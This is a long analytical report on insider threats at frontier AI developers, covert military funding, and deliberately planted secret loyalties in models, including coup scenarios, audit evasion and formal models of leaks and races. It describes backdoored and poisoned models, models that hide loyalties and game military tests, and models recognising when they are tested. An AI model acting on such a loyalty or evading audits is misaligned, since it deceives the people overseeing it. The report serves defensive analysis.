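# Insider Threats, Secret Military Funding and Hidden Agendas in Frontier AI Development

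## Who counts as an insider, and what can be hidden

An insider threat is the danger that someone with trusted access to an organisation will use that access to do harm. Banks, armies and intelligence services have long run programmes against it. In AI, the concern is mainly about frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that build the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Someone who steals such a system gets it without paying to develop it, and someone who secretly alters it can affect everyone who relies on it.

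Funding can also be hidden. Armed forces and intelligence agencies pay for AI work, sometimes on terms that the public and most of a company's own staff may not see. Secret funding and insider threats raise the same worry, that an AI system or the people who build it might serve a principal that users know nothing about. In law and economics, a principal is the person or body whose interests an agent serves.

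### Theft, tampering and steering

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives a standard definition in *Defining Insider Threats*: an insider is anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes current and former employees, contractors, vendors and repair workers with a badge. An insider threat is the potential for such a person to harm the organisation, on purpose or by accident. Examples include losing a storage device and colluding with an outside party who recruits the insider. CISA revised its longer guide for employers on September 9, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive people, but does not assess its broader role in insider incidents.

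*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) proposes extending the term "insider" to AI models, because a model with access to government systems can also misuse its permissions. This report covers only human insiders and treats AI systems that misbehave on their own as a separate problem.

The most familiar insider threat is theft or leaking, often of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can retrain it to remove its safety measures. Research secrets are also worth stealing, and they are harder to protect. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but RAND, a US research institute, points out that research insights are found in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

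Tampering changes what a model does without taking anything. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice because developers can monitor performance, but subversion can be much harder to notice. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. The most ambitious form of subversion would be a secret loyalty, a deliberately implanted disposition to advance one principal's interests without the knowledge of those who use or check the model. Insiders have an advantage in both theft and tampering. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden triggers, notes that they already hold the logins an outsider would have to break in to get.

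The usual definition of an insider threat fits poorly when the people steering a model hold legitimate authority. Suppose a chief executive tells the training staff to make a model favour the company's political allies, and does not tell users. The executive's access is authorised, and the order may break no company rule, since the executive can often change the rules. The company may also benefit, which makes it unclear how "that organization" is harmed. A large funder who asks for the same thing in return for money is even less like the disgruntled employee who steals data.

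The *insider threat* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, gives a national-security definition in which the harm is to "the security of the United States". This definition would cover an executive who works for a foreign state. It fits less well if the executive is helping a domestic faction, and very badly if the hidden principal is a US agency.

Executives also face weaker checks than the people below them. Banerjee and Aarne observe that executives often have authority to override security controls, can explain unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that is supposed to catch them. Criminal law may not make up for these weaker checks. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. But as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested the main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and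 Abuse Act, on employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold, so how it applies to executives is also unclear.

An insider, defined broadly enough to cover all of this, is a person who could use authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or decisions to harm the organisation or the public. This wider definition has a fuzzier boundary. News networks enforce editorial policies and social media companies moderate posts, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred. Disclosure helps a lot in drawing that line, because users can object to the slant a company trains into a model, or go elsewhere, only if the company publishes it.

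Security engineers describe theft as an attack on confidentiality and tampering as an attack on integrity. Confidentiality means that sensitive information stays secret. An engineer who copies a model's weights to a private drive violates it, even though the original model still works as before. Integrity means that data and systems stay free of corruption. Someone would violate it by secretly adding training examples that teach a coding model to write exploitable bugs whenever it sees signs of a US federal contractor's software, even if no secrets leaked and most customers still got good code.

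Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". A change that a chief executive secretly orders is therefore a breach, even though it is authorised. The definition does not cover steering that leaves the model unchanged, such as a decision that only a few people may use it.

### Who can touch a model, from raw data to release

What an insider can do depends largely on where in the development process they work. Developers and hired data workers begin by gathering text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filtering out duplicates and harmful content. At this point almost anyone can influence the model, because anyone can put text online. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories, and that after DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model,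 trained on it, users could get past the model's safety guardrails. Such an attack may not need much text. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). An insider who has read the filtering code can also write text that will get through the filters, which an outsider can only hope to do.

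The next stage is pre-training, in which the model processes this material and the training software adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The engineers who run it can access the weights, and if the developer rents its chips, staff at the outside computing provider potentially can too. The resulting base model is already worth stealing. Crude damage to the weights is usually noticeable, because developers save copies during training and a damaged model's error rate jumps. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about someone replacing the whole file with a poisoned version, and recommend that developers digitally sign each saved copy so that a substitute can be detected.

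In post-training, staff make the base model usable by training it on worked examples, then rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks judge to be good. This shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do. Post-training uses less computing power than pre-training, but a lot of human labour. Most of the data is private, so an attacker generally needs someone inside the company. User ratings are a partial exception, because a coordinated group could push a model in some direction by giving the wrong answers a thumbs-up. Banerjee and Aarne think it likely that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web text, because they expect poisoned data from the internet but may not expect it from colleagues. If they are right, a few employees could have unusual influence over a model through post-training.

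The finished model then goes into a larger system with content filters, web access and other tools. Engineers at this stage can change what users see without altering the model's weights.

Companies usually use a model internally before releasing it to the public. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its announcement. For OpenAI's GPT-4 the gap was about six months. During this period a small group has exclusive access to systems stronger than anything outsiders can use, and may also have versions without the usual safety filters. Some insiders can only put questions to the model, while others can retrain it or reach the weights. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators, in confidence,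 roughly how many people have each level of access. They also quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company conceded that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

Developers keep fine-tuning models in response to feedback after release, so the people with post-training access still matter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how most advanced models are developed and safeguarded, particularly models that companies use only internally.

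### Four degrees of secrecy in funding

Funding is public when anyone can look up who paid, how much and what for. Open records make it possible to count things. Banerjee and Aarne cite an analysis in which the potential value of US Defense Department AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023, while the number of contracts went from 254 to 657. (Potential value is a ceiling. The department may spend much less.)

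For other funding, the public knows that a contract exists, and perhaps its headline value, but the government or the company redacts the tasks, prices or technical terms.

Only people whom the government has cleared may lawfully know the terms of a classified contract, and in some cases only they may know that it exists. A few employees can therefore work on one without their closest colleagues knowing. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models already run on the US military's Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which handle classified information.

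Covert funding hides the true source of the money from the public, from staff or from the recipient itself. A state agency might pay through a foundation or a shell company, and a researcher might accept the grant in good faith. Covert funding can be harder to uncover than a classified contract because there may be nobody at the recipient organization who knows the true source, whereas a classified contract leaves a signed document and some employees who know what they are keeping secret.

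In the United States, outsiders' main tool for getting government records is the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. Anyone may ask a federal agency for records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. One exemption covers classified national-security information and another covers trade secrets and confidential business information, so both can easily apply to a military AI contract. The Act binds only agencies, so nobody can use it to demand a private developer's own copy of a contract. An agency may also refuse to say whether a record exists if the answer would reveal protected information. Requests can work quite well for redacted contracts, but they are nearly useless for covert funding because the requester would have to guess which agency to ask.

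A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information up to the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. Before granting one, the government investigates matters such as the person's finances, foreign contacts and any criminal record. To see a particular file, the holder also needs a work-related reason, known as "need to know". Employees of private contractors can hold clearances. A cleared engineer cannot lawfully discuss classified work with an uncleared colleague, even one whose job is to check the model for safety.

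Clearances protect government secrets, though, and much of what an AI company needs to protect is not a government secret. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities among the areas that need work, but participants did not rate it among the ten most important.

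### Why known cases cannot give a rate

Undiscovered thefts can't be counted, so the number of known cases is only a minimum. If *N* thefts have taken place and each has a probability *p* of coming to light, the expected number of known cases is *N* × *p*. Three known cases could mean three thefts, all of them discovered, or 300 thefts, of which one in a hundred came to light. Estimating the total requires separate knowledge of *p*.

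An absence of known cases is just as hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. If each theft had an even chance of becoming public, independently of the others, five thefts would all stay hidden only about 3% of the time, so the lack of public cases would be reassuring. If the chance were one in twenty, all five would stay hidden about 77% of the time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen, and think that many similar cases are probably not public. That seems a reasonable guess about how rarely thefts become public, but the known cases can't confirm it.

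The public record probably also makes commercial theft look like a larger share of the problem than it is, because other insider threats are less likely to be exposed. An engineer who takes trade secrets to start a rival company has to use them where the old employer may notice, while a spy can pass them on and stay in the job. Tampering doesn't leave a file missing, and hidden steering by a chief executive may come out only if a subordinate recognises it and is willing to say so.

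Some accounts become public years after the events they describe. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Researchers thought the case showed a need for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). The next month AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reported that internal complaints about the company's security began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Its sources were five people familiar with the matter, a selected sample because they were the ones willing to talk.

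## The argument that a few people could steer advanced AI

Taking over a country has always required many people's help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove that requirement. They think a chief executive, a head of state or a handful of officials could use AI systems to seize power, even in an established democracy. Most of the people they worry about are insiders with legitimate authority.

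### Why rulers need other people

In an interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 46, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*), Davidson explains how ordinary coups work. In a military coup, officers order troops to seize important buildings and announce a new government. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on their power one by one, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. Venezuela is his clearest example. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

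Both kinds depend on cooperation. Davidson draws on the book *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh treats a military coup as mostly a matter of expectations. Soldiers don't want to fight their own colleagues, so each unit wants to be on the winning side. The plotters win if they can convince every unit that the others have already joined, which is why they capture radio stations. A tenth of an army can be enough if the rest believe that resistance is hopeless. But the plotters still need that tenth, and afterwards they need clerks, police and workers to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed.

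Forethought cites data showing more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

AI that only helps soldiers and officials do their jobs does little to change this, because a leader still depends on them. Davidson sees a "phase shift" once AI can replace them completely. A ruler could then ignore a strike, and no soldiers would be left to refuse an order. Davidson makes this argument in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the transcript of an interview that the Future of Life Institute released in July 2025.

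### Three ways to do without them

Forethought identifies three risk factors: singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

AI systems with singular loyalties openly put one leader's orders first. Suppose a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some staff ask for broader ethical limits, but managers refuse because these would slow the work. The system will then carry out unethical but legal orders, which might include secretly altering the next model. In a military version, a government rushes out robot soldiers that must obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Davidson told AXRP that such an army would go against the intention of the US Constitution, but that he couldn't be confident the text makes it illegal.

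Leaders might push for this kind of obedience because it makes their jobs easier, even if they aren't planning a coup. It is also hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order. In a constitutional crisis, for example, different authorities may disagree about what the law is.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the ministry or army that uses it while working for someone else. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely person behind such a system, though it could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state. In April 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work. It expected this to change once AI systems could do the work themselves and few people were watching.

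Exclusive access to advanced AI is dangerous even if governments and armies never adopt it. A small group could use AI that is better than any human expert at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, while its opponents have nothing comparable. Forethought expects fewer companies to be able to compete, because the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by early 2027 and because a company whose AI improves its own AI could extend its lead. It also expects access to narrow inside those companies, where executives could demand unmonitored access for themselves and automation would replace the researchers who now need access to do their jobs. Forethought estimates that a company could run millions or billions of copies of its systems if AI becomes as computationally efficient as the human brain by 2030. That condition is highly uncertain, and much of the argument's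 more dramatic material depends on it.

The risk factors also reinforce one another. Openly obedient AI staff could install secret loyalties in later models. Exclusive access would help hide those loyalties, because outside auditors would have only weaker AI to work with. A secretly loyal model could also do poor work for everyone except its principal, which would give the principal exclusive access to its full abilities.

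### From an executive's AI staff to the army

In the coup scenario, an AI company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that follow the chief executive's orders. The chief executive tells these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and no one else sees the order. That generation can then make its successors loyal too. Eventually the company's models help design the software in drones, combat robots and military communications, and make those systems loyal as well. The army tests what it buys, but the company's AI has put great effort into passing the tests. The machines behave normally until the person they are loyal to tells them to act.

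If this is right, an army that inspects its weapons when it buys them may be checking years too late. The rest of the scenario follows from a seemingly minor act, tampering with a model that only a company's own researchers use.

Forethought also describes a fictional case in which the US government merges frontier AI development into a single "Project Prometheus" in 2030. Its head, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems loyal to him. When the President later tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The story is useful mainly for its account of his motives. Reeves never sets out to become a dictator, and at each step he could tell himself that he is preventing something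 worse.

Davidson sees several ways a company's plot could fail. Someone might keep a copy of the model and discover its hidden loyalty five years later with a better test. Training records might survive, and employees might search them. Hundreds of specialised systems, rather than one general-purpose model, would run drones and other equipment, so the plotter would need hidden control over enough of them while military contractors reviewed the designs. Davidson told AXRP that a head of state has an easier time, because a president can publicly demand obedient robots and call it the normal chain of command.

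### Which premises hold in late 2026

When Forethought published its argument, all three risk factors depended on AI far more capable than any system available at the time. Some of what the argument assumed now exists.

| Premise | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI systems do most of the work of building new models | Yes for writing code, but people still make the main decisions |
| People review very little of what those systems do | Yes |
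| A few people can use stronger models than anyone outside | Partly: whole companies have early access, for weeks or months |
| One company is far ahead of all the others | No |
| A model can hide a narrow loyalty from outside testers | Yes, in small models |
| A model can hide a broad loyalty that it acts on at its own discretion | Not shown |
| Models can pass such a loyalty down through several generations | Not shown |
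| AI can replace most soldiers and officials | No |

The largest change is in AI research itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed about it. At Anthropic, AI writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. The company estimates that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 AI agents were working there at any one time. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of this activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

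Pistillo and colleagues are mainly worried about AI agents that misbehave on their own, but the same figures are relevant to a human plot. Few people would witness an executive giving an AI agent an improper order. But people still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to train or release a model, so a plotter in 2026 would still have to get past colleagues. This protection may not last long, because the companies expect to hand the remaining decisions to AI in 2027 or 2028.

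The military premise is much further from being true. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that AI models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support target selection. A corrupted model in those roles could give bad advice or leak secrets. But people still carry the weapons and decide whether to follow orders, so the model could not occupy a capital by itself.

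### How secret loyalties differ from one another

Kwon, Davidson and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does. A narrow loyalty stays inactive until the model receives a specific password or signal, while a broad one leads the model to treat every conversation as a possible opportunity. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do once the loyalty is active. It may always respond in the same way, such as by inserting a particular flaw into code, or it may use its own judgement about what would help its principal most.

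The threat varies with how broadly the model activates and how wide its range of actions is. A model with a password and a fixed response is close to an ordinary backdoor. A model that slips praise for one politician into any conversation activates broadly but has a narrow range of actions. A model with a password and free choice of action resembles a sleeper agent, inactive until triggered and then able to choose what to do. A model that is broad on both dimensions, as in the coup scenario, is always looking for chances to help its principal and decides each time whether the risk of exposure is worth it.

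Nearly all the evidence so far concerns narrow loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes loyalties that researchers built into small open models. Testers who could only question the models mostly missed them. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether anyone could build broad loyalties with current methods. The coup argument requires broad loyalties, or something close to them, because nobody can specify years ahead exactly what a military system should do during a coup.

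Broad loyalties would probably also be harder to detect with existing tools. Many backdoor detectors search for a trigger, but Kwon points out in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a model that evaluates each situation may have no fixed trigger.

A loyalty can also be weaker than outright service. According to the essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a model might work harder for its principal than for other people, or trust the principal's word more than it should. It might also pick up such a bias by accident. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model knew who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, which by definition requires intent. But outsiders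 had no easy way to check xAI's explanation, and if accidental favouritism is common, someone who deliberately gives a model a secret loyalty can more easily claim it was an accident.

### What would have to go right for the plotter

A secret loyalty could do catastrophic harm only if the plotter instills the intended loyalty in the model, the model keeps it hidden, and the model is both capable enough and in the right position to act on it.

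Training often has side effects, so an attempt to give a model a secret loyalty might not produce the intended one. Models trained only to write insecure code have also turned malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A plotter who wanted a model to quietly favour one dictator might get one that praises dictators in general, which would expose the plot. The narrow loyalties researchers have built so far mostly stayed narrow, but *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* reports that one broadened during a later stage of training meant to make the model follow written principles. Since companies keep training their models after release, a loyalty could change after it was planted.

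Concealment is the least certain condition. A human spy can think and meet contacts in private, but many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can read it and block any private channel between models. However, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

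Any one of three abilities might be enough: automating AI research, persuading people far better than humans can, or controlling large numbers of robots. Automated research will probably come first. A loyal model with that ability would have good reason to wait, behaving perfectly for years and passing its loyalty on to its successors.

### Why a planted loyalty may be easier to stop than an accidental one

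AI safety researchers have long worried about models that acquire harmful hidden goals by accident in training. For five reasons, a loyalty that someone deliberately builds into a model should be easier to guard against, though still not easy. Each reason depends on conditions that a powerful insider might be able to change.

Defenders who know how someone might install a secret loyalty can install one in a test model, study the traces it leaves and look for the same traces in other models. Accidental goals give them no known method to copy. The approach works only if the defenders have AI and computing power at least as good as the attacker's, so it would fail if the attacker had exclusive access to better systems. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker who knows which audits a company uses can also keep adjusting the model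 until it passes them.

A plotter who uses AI systems as researchers also has to tell them what to do, in requests specific enough to follow and probably in plain language. Such requests are easier to monitor than the reasoning of a superhuman machine, and Forethought recommends logging and reviewing them. But if the plotter is the chief executive, the person who controls the logs may be an employee whom the plotter can dismiss.

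Models from different companies are unlikely to share a secret loyalty, such as to one company's founder, so a government can buy from several companies and have the models check one another. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that one company's system could control a robot while another's could shut it down. This check is less reliable against accidental misalignment, because if aligning models is very hard, every company may fail at it in the same way.

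The cross-checking argument may be the strongest of the five reasons while several companies compete, but it would fail if one of them pulled far ahead. Rivals' models might then be too weak to understand what they were checking, and the army might have only one serious supplier. Some people who make this argument still think one company is more likely than not to pull ahead, because AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a large one. A state with agents inside every leading company could also defeat the cross-check.

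People, unlike a training process, can also be punished. An employee who installs a loyalty in a model risks prison and the end of a career, and once caught is unlikely to get a second chance. The threat of punishment is weaker for others. A foreign government that tampers with a model faces diplomatic consequences and possibly sanctions, according to Banerjee and Aarne. A plotter who expects to control the state may not worry much about being prosecuted by it.

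Finally, the list of plausible principals is short. A secret loyalty must be to someone, unlike an accidental goal, which could be almost anything. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a conference paper by Kwon's group, calls this a foothold for defenders. One rough count gives about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, officials in the United States and allied countries who might misuse such a model, and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical employee with access to the training systems brings the list to between 500 and 2,000 people.

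Auditors could check whether the model treats any of the listed names differently. They could also pretend to be the principal, since a model that takes special orders from someone has to recognise that person somehow. Checking names is much more practical when the list is short. If a test wrongly flags one innocent name in a hundred, a list of 25 names would produce a false alarm about once in every four audits, which is manageable. A list of 2,000 would produce about 20 in each audit, and investigators would have to clear them all. A careful plotter would also prepare the model for the obvious questions.

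### Doubts about the scenario, and estimates of its likelihood

The blogger Scott Alexander takes the risks of advanced AI seriously but doubts the scenario in which the chief executive of an AI company stages a coup. In *My AI Opinions* he writes that he "can't make it hang together". The chief executive would need help from members of the alignment team, who shape and test the model's values, and from security staff, who ought to notice unauthorised changes. Alexander compares this to a hospital boss persuading doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. Such conspiracies are rare because they require many people to agree to something terrible and keep quiet about it.

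Alexander's objection is a good one against a plot in 2026, when a company still needs those people. It is weaker against the scenario Forethought describes, in which AI systems have already taken over their jobs and the chief executive doesn't need to recruit anyone. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. The objection will continue to hold if companies keep enough people building and checking models, but not if they hand nearly all of that work to AI before anyone has reliable tests for hidden loyalties.

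Alexander finds a government coup scarier, although he thinks the US public would have many chances to learn about it and stop it. He also expects life would probably go fine after most successful coups, since a dictator with complete security and enormous wealth would have little reason to be cruel. That seems optimistic, and Forethought draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the dictator's security, because a ruler who needs nobody's cooperation has no practical reason to treat anyone well.

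Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a different doubt. He argued that a company that can build a model with a secret loyalty has shown that models can hide their goals, so its chief executive should worry that the model is only pretending to be loyal to them. He added that heads of AI companies already have comfortable lives, so even a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to a hostile machine is a bad gamble for them. Davidson replied that the company could keep some of its best tests secret from the model, and that a company willing to release a model widely has already accepted much of this risk. He conceded that a plotter would want to push AI into the army faster than a cautious company would, so real fear of misalignment should hold some people back. But *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that many attackers might accept a 90%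 chance of losing control to AI in return for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

Published probabilities are scarce, and the main ones come from Davidson. Asked on AXRP about the United States, he said 10%, but called the number "very made up". He assumed that a few steps are quite likely, such as power becoming concentrated in a small number of companies. He gave perhaps two others about a 40% chance each, namely that an executive decides to do something as flagrant as installing a secret loyalty, and that it works. Together these two give 16%, and the more likely steps lower the figure a little. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a head of state could attempt a coup as well as a company.

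In the July 2025 interview, Davidson again put the risk for the United States at about 10%, now over the next 30 years, compared with around 2% if AI played no part. The gap is probably more informative than either figure because it reflects how much of his concern comes from AI rather than existing political trends. But both figures are one person's judgement, and Davidson is a leading proponent of the argument.

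Alexander sees a 30% chance that, if AI doesn't eliminate humanity, humanity's potential will still suffer permanent damage. That figure covers partly misaligned AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as abhorrent regimes. He doesn't say how much of it comes from coups, so it isn't an estimate of coup risk.

When the interviewer asked about the next five years, Davidson declined to give a number. He said he saw a risk on that timescale only because AI might take over AI research. He could imagine that happening within about three years, with a few people controlling superintelligent AI a year later and a seizure of power a year after that.

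## Formal models of how long secrets last and what secrecy does to a race

Scott Alexander's main doubt about a coup by an AI company's chief executive was that too many people would have to keep it secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, expressed the same intuition as a formula. He built it to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but it applies to any secret that many people share.

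### How quickly a large secret leaks

Suppose *N* people know a secret, and each has a probability *p* of revealing it in any given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that it comes out within *t* years is then:

1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

Here (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that all *N* people get through a year without leaking, so 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that at least one of them leaks. Grimes uses this as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks arrive at random, so the exponential gives the chance of at least one leak in *t* years. Using a probability as a rate is a shortcut that makes little difference for small groups, but it means the formula never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, even if a million people know the secret.

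Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and solved for *p*. For PRISM he used six years and 30,000 people, the agency's entire staff. A 50% chance over six years means about 0.12 leaks a year, or a yearly chance of 4.09 in a million for each of the 30,000 people, so his arithmetic is right. The Tuskegee figure is 4.2 in a million and the FBI figure is 245 in a million.

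Grimes used the lowest figure in order to be generous to the people keeping the secret. The choice matters a lot, as the chances of exposure within ten years show:

| People who know | *p* = 4.09 in a million | *p* = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 96.5% | More than 99.9% |

With the lower *p*, a group that wants to keep its risk of exposure under 5% can have 1,257 members if the secret must last ten years, but only 125 if it must last a century.

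These figures assume that the group stays the same size. Grimes also modelled groups that shrink as members die, but made a mistake in doing so. nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, that some of his curves fell over time, as if a secret that had come out could become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the changing leak rate year by year and leaves the results for constant groups unchanged.

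### Why the leak rate is so uncertain

Three cases are very few, and another reader in the same online discussion objected that estimates differing more than fiftyfold couldn't give a general value of *p*. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none, which is fair, but the formula is still not much use for prediction.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the more basic objection that Grimes could study only secrets that came out, so his estimates of *p* may be too high. Hagen also thinks that Grimes counted the wrong people, since most of the agency's employees probably knew nothing about PRISM. Including them would make *p* too low. If only 300 people knew, *p* would be about 409 in a million per person per year, a hundred times Grimes's figure. Grimes acknowledged both problems and thought that his *p* was more likely too low than too high,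 but there is no good way to check.

Hagen's complaint about Tuskegee is easier to settle. Grimes counted from 1947, by which time penicillin had made the study clearly unethical, but officials had deceived the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers the Tuskegee estimate to about 2.6 in a million, below the figure Grimes treated as the best case for secrecy.

The formula also assumes that people leak independently of one another, but colleagues share a culture, an employer and often the same fear of prosecution. Suppose that half of all secret projects are so disciplined that *p* is a hundredth of Grimes's figure, and that *p* is about twice his figure in the other half. The average *p* is unchanged, but the chance that a project with 100,000 people is exposed within ten years falls from 96.5% to about 52%, because the disciplined half almost never leaks.

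A leak may not expose a secret if people don't believe it. Hagen notes that Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, described the National Security Agency's mass data collection in 2006, and that two agency employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013.

Well-known secret programmes fit the formula only if *N* is the number of people who understood the secret. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the Manhattan Project had nearly 129,000 staff at its peak. If *N* included all of them, the formula would give about a 71% chance of exposure within three years. Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher-machine firm that the CIA secretly co-owned, also kept its secret for decades.

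The number of people who know a secret also matters at AI companies. If only ten people know of a plot, as might be the case in Forethought's scenario, even the higher leak rate gives a 2.4% chance of exposure within ten years. The formula leaves out discovery by outsiders, which Grimes said would raise that chance.

### Whether secrecy makes a race safer

AI developers also keep secrets from one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that a race can become more dangerous when competitors know more about how far along everyone is. This is surprising, because fear of an imaginary rival can also push people into taking risks. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

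"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

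Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In a race between two teams with high enmity, each has an even chance of winning if neither knows anything. Giving up one percentage point of safety raises a team's chance of winning by half a point. It also adds half a point to the chance that the team itself causes a disaster, because it wins half the time. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to give up safety.

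A weak team that learns its own capability knows that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. In this example, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team at the midpoint accepts a 50% chance of disaster if it wins.

If every team's capability is public, safety depends on the gap between the teams. A leader who is far ahead can be careful, but one who is ahead by only 0.1 cuts its safety to 0.1, because any more caution would make it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake. That level of safety means a 90% chance of disaster. Close races are common enough to make public capability the most dangerous case for two bitter rivals.

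When rivals are less hostile and skill is rewarded less, public information is safer than private information. The runner-up minds losing less, so a leader who can see the gap can take precautions with only a small lead. With five bitter rivals, what the teams know makes little difference to safety, and reducing the number of competitors would help far more than keeping secrets from them.

### How luck changes the result

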